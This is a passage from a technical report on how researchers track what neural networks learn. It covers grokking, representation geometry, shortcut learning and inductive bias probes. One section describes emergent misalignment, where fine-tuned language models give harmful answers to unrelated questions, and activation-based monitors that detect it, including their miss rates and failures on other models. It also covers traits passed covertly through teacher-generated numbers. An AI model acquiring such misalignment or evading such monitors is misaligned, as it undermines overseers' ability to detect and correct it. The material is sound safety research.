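The measures are less useful for forecasting. In five runs that differed only in their random starting weights, memorization was complete by about epoch 1,400 every time, but the later phases came at different times. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the sudden improvement will happen.

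### Measures designed with hindsight

Computing either loss at epoch 2,000 requires knowing which frequencies the network will use at epoch 40,000, and these differ between runs. The other four networks with the same design used three or four frequencies each, mostly different ones. The original measures could therefore be used only after training, to reconstruct what had happened.

Nanda and colleagues also tried a version of excluded loss that doesn't require knowing the final frequencies. It computes the loss separately for each of the 56 distinct frequencies and takes the largest value. The curves were broadly similar. Researchers could use this version during training, but only if they already knew that the solution would consist of waves. Nanda and colleagues also found grokking on three other tasks, including five-digit addition, when training data were limited, but they report only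 training and test losses for those tasks.

Even within modular addition, some measures don't carry over to other training methods. Nanda and colleagues also tracked how strongly the embeddings concentrate on a few frequencies, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 when a few dominate. It was between 0.55 and 0.80 in the networks they list that were trained with weight decay. Networks trained with dropout instead had values of 0.19 to 0.26, although their test accuracy was about 99.6% or higher. Someone who had calibrated this measure on the weight-decay networks would have wrongly concluded that the dropout networks hadn't generalized.

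### A three-stage account

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, return to the same task with a simpler network, which has a single hidden layer of 512 units. They used remainders after division by 23 and trained on 75% of the pairs. Each trained hidden unit responds to a single frequency. To track how this comes about, they measured how far each unit's Fourier coefficients $\nu_i$ were concentrated:

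$$\text{IPR} = \frac{\sum_i \nu_i^4}{\bigl(\sum_i \nu_i^2\bigr)^2}.$$

This is 1 if only one coefficient is nonzero and $1/n$ if $n$ coefficients are equally large. They also tracked the size of the parameters and whether each unit's input and output waves were correctly aligned.

They describe one stage of memorization and two of generalization. During memorization, the updates mainly reduce the training loss, and the network fits its data with a noisy mixture of frequencies. In the first generalization stage, each unit's strongest frequency keeps growing while weight decay prunes the others, and the test loss drops sharply. In the second, from about step 10,000, weight decay dominates and slowly raises the test accuracy toward 100%.

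These stages don't correspond one to one with the phases in the transformer. The transformer's parameters shrank while its algorithm formed, but in He and colleagues' network they kept growing during the first generalization stage. Parameter size is therefore not a progress measure that transfers between setups.

Test accuracy was also misleading in this experiment. The network first adds the vectors for its two inputs, so it can't distinguish 3 + 8 from 8 + 3. With 75% of pairs in the training set, about 72% of test pairs appear there in reverse order, and a network could get all of these right by memorization alone. He et al. report that after memorization their network was right on these reversed pairs and failed completely on pairs that were new in both orders. Unless the two groups were scored separately, a test accuracy above 70% would look like partial generalization.

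He and colleagues also explain how a unit comes to have its frequency. With small random starting weights, each unit begins with a little of every frequency. All of them grow, and the one that comes to dominate started out large, with its input and output waves nearly aligned. They prove this for a simplified network that squares its activations. In principle, researchers could use this to predict some of the final frequencies from the starting weights.

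It also means that choosing the key frequencies after training introduces a bias. If the transformer behaves similarly, its eventual key frequencies were slightly stronger than average before training, so a measure based on them would start with a small advantage. The bias can't have been large, because the restricted loss stayed high throughout memorization.

### Effective rank during pretraining

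Nobody knows the final algorithm of a large language model, so researchers who monitor one often track general properties of its representation instead. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, used two measures of how evenly the variance is spread over the principal components. If $p_i$ is the share of variance along component $i$, the effective rank is

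$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Bigr).$$

Effective rank is the exponential of the kind of entropy that Schulte and Rügamer compared with intrinsic dimension. Four components with equal variance give an effective rank of 4. If one component has 70% of the variance and the other three have 10% each, the effective rank is about 2.6.

The other measure is the exponent $\alpha$ in the approximation $\sigma_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$, where $\sigma_i$ is the variance along component $i$ and the components are ordered from largest variance to smallest. If $\alpha = 1$, the tenth component has a tenth of the variance of the first, and if $\alpha = 2$, it has a hundredth. A larger $\alpha$ means the variance is more concentrated in the first few components, so the effective rank is usually lower.

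Li and colleagues computed both measures from the last layer's activations on 15,000 passages of web text, using saved checkpoints of Pythia and of OLMo-2, another family of open language models. The loss fell almost steadily during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The geometry went through three phases:

- *Warmup.* The representation quickly collapses onto a few directions, and the model repeats itself regardless of context.
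- *Expansion.* The effective rank increases by a factor of two to three. Li and colleagues call this phase "entropy-seeking".
- *Compression.* The variance becomes concentrated in the leading directions again, although the largest OLMo-2 model studied later went through further expansion and compression.

To connect the phases with memorization, they compared Pythia's output probabilities with those of a lookup table. The table finds the longest stretch of preceding words that occurs anywhere in the training text and predicts whatever followed it there. In nearly 89% of cases, this stretch was at most five tokens long. The correlation between the model and the table peaked late in the expansion phase. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mostly afterward, during compression, while accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved through both phases.

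This resembles the shift from memorization to a general rule in modular addition, but the evidence is much weaker. Li and colleagues describe their findings as "primarily correlational", and two of their experiments make the connection doubtful.

One experiment reproduced all three phases in a small linear classifier. This required only that some classes be more common than others and that the model have fewer dimensions than classes. Removing either condition eliminated the compression phase. The researchers present this as an explanation of the phases, and it may be a good one. But the linear model also works as a null model. It goes through compression even though it has no long-range structure in language to learn, so compression in a language model is little evidence that the model is learning such structure.

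In the other, Li and colleagues removed parts of the trained models' representations. Keeping only the ten leading directions reduced the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model's SciQ accuracy from 0.970 to 0.155, while removing those ten left it at 0.966. They conclude, correctly, that the whole spectrum matters. But the results also show that accuracy, at least on this task, hardly depends on the directions with the most variance, so it is unclear why concentrating variance there should make the model better.

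Effective rank also changes after pretraining. In one eight-billion-parameter model, it rose during training on example responses and then on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, but fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On competition mathematics, 2,400 steps of that reinforcement learning made the model more likely to solve a problem within 16 attempts but less likely within 256. A fall in effective rank accompanied better factual answers in pretraining but a narrower range of solutions during reinforcement learning, so anyone monitoring it has to find out what a change means at each stage of training.

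### Trait directions during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. Developers may know in advance which side effects they want to avoid, such as a tendency to flatter users, and this allows a more specific monitor. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes one method, the persona vectors of Chen and colleagues (2025). The activations come from two groups of responses, one that shows the trait and one that doesn't, and the persona vector is the difference between their averages:

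$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without trait}}.$$

Researchers can generate the two groups automatically from a description of the trait in words.

The projection $h \cdot v / \lVert v \rVert$ measures how far a training example with activation vector $h$ lies along the trait direction $v$, so one can examine the data before training on them. According to *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Chen and colleagues found strong correlations between the projections of training data and the resulting changes in behavior. The method covers only traits that somebody has thought to name. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* tries to fill that gap by clustering activation differences to find unexpected behaviors, then tracing them to particular training examples.

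The same kind of vector can track a model while it trains. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) examines a case in which a student model acquires a trait, such as a fondness for some animal, by training on lists of numbers written by a teacher model prompted to have that trait. Over the first 1,000 training steps, the shift in the student's activations became steadily more similar to the direction associated with the trait in the teacher. For students trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt, the similarity stayed at about 0.1, so fine-tuning on just any numbers does not explain the rise.

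Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested how well such a monitor detects a real problem. Models fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, sometimes start to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Nghiem and colleagues extracted seven directions from each model before fine-tuning, for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (acceptance of correction), sycophancy and confidence. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and computed

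$$\Delta s_t = \bigl(\bar{h}_{\text{now}} - \bar{h}_{\text{start}}\bigr) \cdot d_t$$

for each direction $d_t$, where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation vector. They then fitted a statistical model that predicts the share of misaligned answers from the seven numbers, using runs on four data sets. They tested it on three others, with four language models of seven to nine billion parameters. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned. The table shows error rates in percent on 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous.

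| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| One persona vector for "evil" | 3.7 | 25.5 |
| Overall size of the activation shift | 24.0 | 2.0 |
| Training loss | 47.0 | 15.9 |

Seven random directions missed 43.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven unrelated concepts, such as humor and formality, missed 36.9%. The result therefore depends on the choice of directions, not just their number. In another control, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned models on dangerous and harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. The harmless answers also moved the activations, up to 72% as far as the dangerous ones did, but the monitor flagged less than 1% of safe checkpoints.

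The table's first row shows results for the best of three statistical models that Nghiem and colleagues tried. A linear model with the same seven inputs missed 16.6% and wrongly flagged 21.1%. The monitor also gave little advance warning. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm at the same checkpoint as the behavioral test in 16, earlier in four and later in four. It is useful mainly because it takes fewer resources than testing behavior.

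The monitor also transferred unevenly to other models. Without new calibration, it worked well on one larger model, Phi-4, but missed every dangerous checkpoint of another, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. Recalibrating it on that model's runs reduced the misses to 16.4%. When calibrated on models that started out well behaved, it failed on models that were already misaligned before fine-tuning, and recalibration didn't solve this.

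Reading such a monitor's output as a description of the model's character would be a mistake. Nghiem and colleagues say that the seven numbers work jointly and aren't separate tests of seven traits. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compares 24 versions of one model, each fine-tuned toward a different trait, by the average shift in their activations on 50 neutral prompts. A direction common to all the versions accounted for about half the length of each shift, and all 276 pairs of shifts had positive cosine similarity. Even after removing the common direction, traits that were opposites in behavior didn't appear as opposite directions. Part of a shift toward a trait direction may therefore reflect fine-tuning in general rather than that trait.

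### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Researchers have to choose trait directions in advance, but they can also compare a model before and after fine-tuning without a trait in mind. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues ran both versions on 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning data. They took the activations of a middle layer at the first five tokens and averaged the difference between the two versions at each position.

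To interpret the average difference vector, the researchers insert it into a prompt designed to make the model output the tokens the vector corresponds to. For a model that had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers, these tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The researchers also add the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it generates text. When they did this to a model trained on false facts about baking, it wrote cake instructions when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

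People easily see what they expect in such outputs, so Minder and colleagues had a language model infer what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned for, without giving it the answers. A second language model graded its descriptions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that the description identified the broad subject, and higher grades required specific details.

| Information given | Questions to the models | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
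|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The average difference thus contains a lot of information about the fine-tuning data that is hard to get from conversation. To find out how this difference affects the model, Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned activations along that direction with those of the original model. Performance on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tested. Performance on unrelated text improved in two of them, and in the third the effect was no larger than for comparison directions. They interpret the difference as overfitting. Every fine-tuning example concerned the same subject, so the model could reduce its loss by always favoring that subject. In this report's terms, this is a shortcut, because it helps on the fine-tuning data and hurts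 elsewhere.

The comparison directions were differences between activations at two random points in ordinary text. Directions drawn at random would have been too weak a baseline, because the later layers may ignore most of them.

The traces largely disappear when the fine-tuning data are less uniform. Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into 40,000 documents that taught false facts. Adding one ordinary text for every ten documents reduced the traces significantly, and with equal amounts of each, the average grade never rose above 2. The mixing also weakened the models' learning of the false facts, especially in one small Llama model, but didn't eliminate it. Fine-tuning a model for general conversation left little or no detectable trace. A readable trace is therefore good evidence of what a model was trained on, but a model without one may still have learned from its data.

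### Measures used for selection

Developers can use measures of a model's representations to guide training as well as to monitor it. Li and colleagues suggest that the geometry of representations could help developers choose which pretraining checkpoint to fine-tune, and a developer with a persona vector could delete the training examples that project most strongly onto it. Both may improve the model, but the measure is then no longer independent evidence that the result is good.

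Suppose each checkpoint's reading is its true quality plus an error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest reading among 20 such checkpoints will average about 2.64. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread in readings, so on average only half of that, 1.32, is quality. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest reading therefore tends to find one well above average, but its reading overstates its quality by a factor of about two.

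Measuring the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts removes any error that came from the choice of prompts, but not error that comes from the checkpoint itself. For instance, if the measure also responds to a shortcut, selection will favor checkpoints that use the shortcut, and they will score just as well on the new prompts.

Filtering training data has a similar effect. If 1,000 of 10,000 examples teach flattery, and a persona vector flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest, deleting everything it flags leaves 8,550 harmless examples and 100 that teach flattery. The same vector will flag none of the remaining examples, because everything it flags has been deleted. A model trained on these data may also show little movement along the vector, since the remaining flattery examples are the kind that the vector misses.

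The remedy is to judge the result by a measure that was not used to select it. Martini and colleagues chose their best pendulum network by its mutual information on held-out videos, then reported how accurately a probe could recover the angle, which they had not used to choose it. Nghiem and colleagues propose using their monitor to decide when to run a full behavioral evaluation, which then provides the evidence. Developers who do this should also evaluate a random sample of the checkpoints that the monitor did not flag, because otherwise they won't know how many dangerous ones it misses.

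## Shortcuts that look like structure

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but will stop predicting it when conditions change. It can pass nearly every check described so far because the pattern is in the data, the network has learned it, and the output depends on it. A comparison with a random network therefore favors the trained one, and an intervention changes the output as predicted.

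Suppose that a network has to detect a disease from scans, and that half of the scans are positive (the patient has the disease). One hospital treats most of the sick patients and prints a small mark on its scans, so the mark appears on 95% of positive scans and 5% of negative ones. A latent variable that encodes only the mark then gives an accuracy of

$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.95 = 0.95.$$

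If the mark later appears on a share $q$ of scans whether or not the patient is sick, the accuracy becomes

$$0.5q + 0.5(1-q) = 0.5,$$

whatever $q$ is.

Following the mark can still give the most accurate diagnoses when the scans also contain real medical evidence. Suppose they show a true sign of the disease that is right 90% of the time and whose errors are independent of the mark. The mark changes the odds of disease by a factor of 0.95/0.05 = 19, and the sign changes them by a factor of only 9, so a network that weighs both perfectly follows the mark whenever the two conflict. It therefore makes the same diagnoses as a network that reads only the mark. A network that uses only the true sign is less accurate on ordinary test data, at 90% against 95%.

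The ordinary test data contain the evidence needed to find the fault. Of 10,000 scans, 500 break the pattern. The network that follows the mark gets all of them wrong, while one that uses the true sign gets about 450 right. Anyone who knows about the mark can score those 500 scans separately, but discovering the mark is hard.

The review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* reports that hospital identifiers and scanner properties influence real medical networks. In genetics, *Current cancer driver variant predictors learn to recognize driver genes* finds that programs meant to identify cancer-causing mutations learn to recognize the genes involved instead of the mutations' effects. The paper distinguishes this from overfitting because a confounder can raise the score on both training and test data.

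### Clustered explanations

Researchers often call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans relied on his questioners' facial expressions and couldn't answer when he didn't see a face.

The best-known case in machine learning also involves horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, studied two image classifiers that both had excellent test accuracy on a collection of 9,963 photographs. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backward from the output $f(x)$ and divides it among the $d$ inputs, here the pixels, so that

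$$\sum_{p=1}^{d} R_p = f(x).$$

The relevances $R_p$ form a map of the places that contributed to the decision. A clustering algorithm then grouped similar maps together.

For one classifier, the maps for horse photographs fell into four groups. One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two highlighted a source tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag, and apparently nobody had noticed. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out, the evidence for "horse" became much weaker. When they pasted it onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

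The classifier that used the tag was an older design based on Fisher vectors, not a neural network. The neural network focused on the horse and rider, and cutting out the tag hardly affected it. But it used a different shortcut to recognize airplanes. The researchers had padded the borders of the pictures to make them square, and the padding on airplane pictures was mostly plain blue. People who inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand missed this, and only the clustering revealed it.

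The clustering shows that a classifier reaches the same answer in several ways, but a person still has to look at each group and recognize that a source tag is not part of a horse. This is easy for a tag in a corner, but it would be harder for a cue that covers the whole picture, such as a tint from a particular scanner, because a map of locations would not distinguish it from the object.

### Why two pictures have similar representations

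Many networks are now trained without labels for any particular task, and other people then build classifiers on their representations. A shortcut in the representation can affect all of these classifiers. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, therefore explain the similarity between two representations, for which they need no task at all. If $\Phi_k(x)$ is the $k$-th activation for picture $x$, the similarity of $x$ and $x'$ is $\sum_k \Phi_k(x)\Phi_k(x')$, and their method computes

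$$\text{BiLRP} = \sum_k \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x)) \otimes \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x')).$$

Here $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one map by every entry of the other. The result shows how much each pair of regions, one from each picture, contributes to the similarity.

PubMedCLIP is a network trained to match medical images with their captions. A classifier built on its representation detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. All the positive scans came from one collection, and most of the negative ones came from another. On the collection that contained both kinds, the classifier wrongly flagged 40% of the negative scans, though this figure is rough because the test set had only 25 of them. Stronger evidence came from explanations that highlight the image regions making two scans' representations similar, which do not depend on that figure. They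 showed that pairs of positive scans had similar representations because both contained written annotations. A person still had to recognize the highlighted regions as writing and know that writing is not a symptom.

Kauffmann and colleagues found the same weakness in CLIP, the general-purpose network from which PubMedCLIP derives. They compared it with SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn to represent different crops of the same picture similarly, and with a network trained on labels. The table shows how accurately, in percent, classifiers built on these networks distinguished kinds of truck or fish.

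| Network | Trucks | Trucks, logo added to every picture | Fish | Fish, only pictures with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained on labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The logo result is convincing because the same change barely affected the other networks. The fish result is less clear because the network trained on labels also dropped two points. Pictures with people may simply be harder, which could explain more than half of SimCLR's drop but not most of Barlow Twins' drop.

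Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these shortcuts more to the training objectives than to the data. Text and faces help CLIP match a picture with its caption. A person in the middle of a photograph is often enough to show that two crops come from the same picture, so SimCLR and Barlow Twins can largely meet their objectives without representing the fish. If this is right, collecting more photographs of the same kind would not solve the problem.

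### Units unlike the rest of their layer

Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, search for shortcuts without using any data. They assume that a unit with an unwanted role, such as detecting watermarks, will behave unlike most other units in its layer. For each unit $i$, they start from random noise and adjust the picture until it activates the unit as strongly as possible. They make several such pictures, run them through the network, and average the activations of the whole layer to get a vector $r_i$. The distance between two units is

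$$d(i,j) = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \cos(r_i, r_j)}{2}},$$

which is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and about 0.71 if they are at right angles. An algorithm then lists the outliers.

Bykov and colleagues first tested the method on a network trained to recognize 200 classes of ordinary photographs and ten of handwritten digits, where they knew in advance that the output units for digits were the odd ones. The method detected those units with an AUROC of 0.87 when it used the distance measure and outlier algorithm they used later. They then examined four widely used image networks.

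| Network | Units in the layer | Outliers listed | Recognized as detectors of Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 6 | 1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 1,280 | 13 | 4 |
| DenseNet121 | 1,024 | 10 | 1 |
| CLIP (ResNet50 version) | 2,048 | 6 | 0 |

The networks other than CLIP were trained on ImageNet, which has no class for writing, so these detectors probably respond to watermarks. A person had to notice that the artificial pictures contained shapes like Chinese characters. To confirm that the ResNet18 unit responds to characters, Bykov and colleagues added random ones to ordinary pictures. The unit's activation distinguished the altered pictures from the originals with an AUROC of 0.94.

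Nobody recognized most of the outliers as shortcuts. The strongest outlier in CLIP responded to white backgrounds, and the other five seemed to represent rare but natural things. An outlier is therefore a reason to examine a unit, but does not by itself show that the unit has learned a shortcut. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that the method can also miss a shortcut that many units share. If nearly every unit in the hospital example encoded the mark, the outlier would be the unit that still encoded the disease.

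### Testing a list of suspected features

Researchers who can name the likely cues in advance can test for each one. Penzel, Reimers and colleagues, in *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence*, did this for networks that learned to distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. Let $Y$ be the true label, $\hat{Y}$ the network's prediction, and $X$ a feature such as the patient's age. The null hypothesis is

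$$\hat{Y} \perp\!\!\!\perp X \mid Y,$$

which means that, among pictures with the same true label, the feature says nothing about the prediction.

The test must condition on the label because, in the hospital example, the mark correlates with the predictions of any accurate network, even one that ignores the mark. Among positive scans alone, a network that reads only the mark calls every marked scan positive and every unmarked one negative, while a network that uses only the true sign calls about 90% of each group positive. The test therefore depends on scans that break the pattern, and there would be none if the mark appeared on every positive scan and no negative one.

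No single test of this kind is reliable for every distribution of continuous data, so Penzel and colleagues used three and took the majority result. In an artificial task where only two of 100 inputs mattered, the untrained network appeared to use 26 inputs, while the trained one appeared to use only the two that mattered.

For the skin pictures, they chose twelve features. Four were medically relevant (asymmetry, border, color and certain structures visible under magnification), and four were known sources of bias (age, sex, skin color and colorful patches stuck near the lesion). The other four, such as the picture's number in the archive, should have been nearly useless. They ran the tests after every training batch for two networks, one starting from random weights and the other pretrained on ImageNet.

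By the end of training, both networks used all four sources of bias. Among the medical features, the pretrained network relied more on the border, and the other relied more on the magnified structures. Overall accuracy alone would not have revealed this.

Both networks also seemed to use the archive number, which isn't visible in the picture. Penzel and colleagues recognized that the archive contains several data sets numbered consecutively, so the number indicates where a picture came from. For the other features too, the test detects a dependence on the feature or on something that accompanies it. Penzel and colleagues say this does not show that changing the feature would change the prediction. Because the test examines only the network's predictions, it also can't show where in the network the information is.

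### An easy cue that is partly right

The hospital mark has no medical meaning, but even a cue that is part of the right answer can stop a network from learning the rest. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) reports this in microscope images of prostate tissue. The researchers imaged the same tissue twice, once in infrared, with ten channels that measure the tissue's chemistry, and once in ordinary color after staining. They then trained the same kind of network on each type of image to recognize small tiles that contained a tumor.

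The infrared images should have been at least as useful, but the network trained on them classified only 76.4% of test tiles correctly, compared with 83.9% for the network trained on stained images. Always answering "no tumor" would have been right about 69% of the time. To check whether the infrared images lacked the necessary information, Oh and colleagues trained another network to convert them into artificial stained images. A classifier trained on these reached 83.2%, so the infrared images did contain the information.

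They then replaced every infrared tile with its average spectrum, which left ten numbers and no shapes at all, and trained the network again.

| Infrared input | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole tile | 87.6 | 76.4 |
| Average spectrum only | 82.6 | 76.0 |

The shapes added five points on the training tiles and almost nothing on new patients. The two networks also gave the same answer for 84% of tiles. With stained images, the same treatment reduced test accuracy by more than 20 points.

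Oh and colleagues explain this by simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. The average spectrum is easy to compute and fits most of the training tiles, so once the network has learned it, learning about shapes would reduce the training error only a little. The network fits some of the remaining tiles with small additions to the spectral rule, but these additions fail on new patients. In stained images, color alone fits the training tiles badly, so the network has to learn textures and edges. When Oh and colleagues trained networks on single infrared channels, the networks given more useful channels relied less on fine detail, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

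The geometry of the representation fits this account. In the last hidden layer, the two-neighbor estimate of intrinsic dimension was 43.8 for infrared images and 63.3 for stained images. Ansuini and colleagues had found that networks with lower estimates were more accurate, but here the infrared network had the lower estimate and performed worse. It had discarded useful variables along with the useless ones.

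The study included only 14 patients, so each test set contained about four. The researchers acknowledge that they took the tumor labels from the stained images, which may have favored the networks trained on those images. They also note that another study found spatial detail helpful in infrared images when every pixel had a label, so the failure is not inevitable with infrared data.

### Confirming and removing a shortcut

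All these methods identify cues that the network may rely on. To confirm that it relies on one, researchers change that cue and nothing else, or collect data in which the cue no longer predicts the answer, and measure accuracy again. In the hospital example, they could erase the mark from every scan. A network that follows the mark would then call every scan negative and be right half of the time. They could also balance the data, but a balanced set drawn from the 10,000 scans could contain only 250 of each of the four combinations (positive or negative, marked or unmarked), or 1,000 scans in total.

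A drop in accuracy is not quite enough to show that a network relied on a shortcut, because an edited picture may be harder to classify for other reasons. The horse and truck experiments are persuasive because the same edit hardly affected a comparison network.

Researchers can also remove the cue from the representation. If $u$ is a vector of length 1 in the direction that encodes the mark, they replace each activation vector $h$ by

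$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u.$$

For the network that combines the mark and the true sign, this lowers accuracy from 95% to 90% on the original data but raises it from 50% to 90% when the mark is unrelated to the disease. So when removal works, accuracy on ordinary test data should drop slightly.

Suppose that $h = m u + s v$, where $u$ is the mark's direction and $v$ is perpendicular to it and has the same length. Here $m$ is 1 for marked scans and −1 for unmarked ones, and $s$ does the same for the true sign of disease. To find $u$, we can take only the scans of sick patients and subtract the average activation of the unmarked ones from that of the marked ones, which gives $2u$. Using all the scans would give $2u + 1.44v$ instead, because most marked scans come from sick patients. That is about 36° away from the mark's direction, so removing it would leave some of the mark and take away some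 of the sign. Even with the right $u$, the network may encode the mark elsewhere or nonlinearly, so we still need to measure accuracy without the mark.

There is good evidence that removing a cue works when the cue is irrelevant to the task. Kauffmann and colleagues removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text. Accuracy on trucks with added logos rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, and accuracy on the original pictures did not fall. They had similar success with two systems that detect manufacturing defects by comparing new pictures with pictures of faultless products. Both systems were sensitive to fine-grained noise, so they performed worse when the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, which smoothed out the noise. The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed defects and false alarms and equal 1 for a perfect detector.

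| System | Original pictures | New shrinking method | New method, with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares pixels | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Compares neural-network activations | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

For the system that compares pixels, the share of defects missed had risen from 4% to 26% before the repair.

Removing a cue works much less well when the cue is partly right. Oh and colleagues tried 19 standard remedies on the infrared networks, including random changes to the channels, extra weight on difficult tiles, penalties on simple features, and newer network designs. The remedies raised test accuracy by 0.1 to 4.0 points, and none reached the accuracy obtained with artificial stained images. Oh and colleagues suggest that methods which suppress the spectrum also suppress real information about tumors. Combining the infrared and artificial stained images worked best, at 84.7%, but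 this gives the network a better source of shapes without removing anything.

Further training on a new task does not reliably remove a shortcut. Bykov and colleagues found a DenseNet121 unit that detected Latin text with an AUROC of 0.84. After they fine-tuned all the network's parameters on chest X-rays, the unit's AUROC was still 0.81. They did not show that the fine-tuned network used this unit for its diagnoses, but it easily could, because X-rays often have writing on them.

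## Whether the representation carries over to new tasks

Developers often train one network, called a foundation model, on plentiful data and then adapt it to other tasks for which they have few examples. They hope that what it learned about the source of the data will help with the new tasks. The checks so far don't test this directly. Even if a variable can be read from a network's activations and affects its original output, the network may not use it when learning a new task.

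*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with an inductive bias probe. A few examples never determine a rule uniquely, so the rule a learner infers also depends on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to favor some rules over others. If a network has learned how a system works, it should tend to infer rules that depend on the state of that system.

### The inductive bias probe

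One of their test cases is a walker on a row of five positions. The network reads a list of moves, each one left (L), right (R) or stay, and the walker starts at position 1. The state is the walker's current position, so "R" and "RRL" both lead to the same state, position 2. The probe has four steps:

1. State the candidate structure as a function $\phi$ that assigns a state to every input.
2. Create many small data sets that are consistent with it. For each data set, toss a coin to give every state the value 0 or 1, and label each input with the value of its state. Vafa and colleagues used 100 data sets of 100 examples.
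3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each data set, and let every copy predict labels for the same held-out inputs.
4. Compare the predictions for pairs of inputs that share a state, and for pairs that don't.

The probe doesn't score accuracy, because a data set may say nothing about the state of a held-out input, and then either label is allowed. What matters is which inputs the network treats alike. If $\hat m_D(x)$ is the prediction for input $x$ after fine-tuning on data set $D$, the two measures are

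$$\text{R-IB} = P\bigl(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\bigr),$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\bigl(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\bigr).$$

R-IB measures whether the network treats inputs with the same state alike, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes inputs with different states. Here is an invented example with three inputs and four data sets.

| Input | Position | $D_1$ | $D_2$ | $D_3$ | $D_4$ |
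|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| RRL | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| RR | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two inputs at position 2 agree in 3 of 4 data sets, so R-IB is 0.75. The pairs with different positions agree in 3 of 4 and 2 of 4 data sets, or 5/8 on average, so D-IB is 1 − 5/8 = 0.375. A perfect network would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of about 0.5, because two separate coin tosses agree half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

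Neither R-IB nor D-IB is very informative alone, because a network that always predicts 0 has a perfect R-IB, and one that predicts at random has a perfect D-IB.

### Planetary orbits

Their main experiment tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newtonian mechanics. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and turned each one into a sequence of positions recorded every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a token. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next position.

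The model's predictions for new solar systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. When predicting one hundred steps ahead, it had a mean squared error about a thousandth of that from repeating the last known position.

For the probe, the state was a vector of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the new tasks were linear functions of that vector. Since the outputs were numbers, Vafa and colleagues measured the distance between the network's predictions for two inputs and compared it with the same distance for an oracle, a simple model that received the true state. The distances would have matched if the network had extrapolated like the oracle, but they didn't. The network often gave similar predictions for very different states, and different predictions for similar ones.

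They also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, using the true force at 1% of the points on each orbit. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor, while an oracle that averaged the two nearest labelled states did well.

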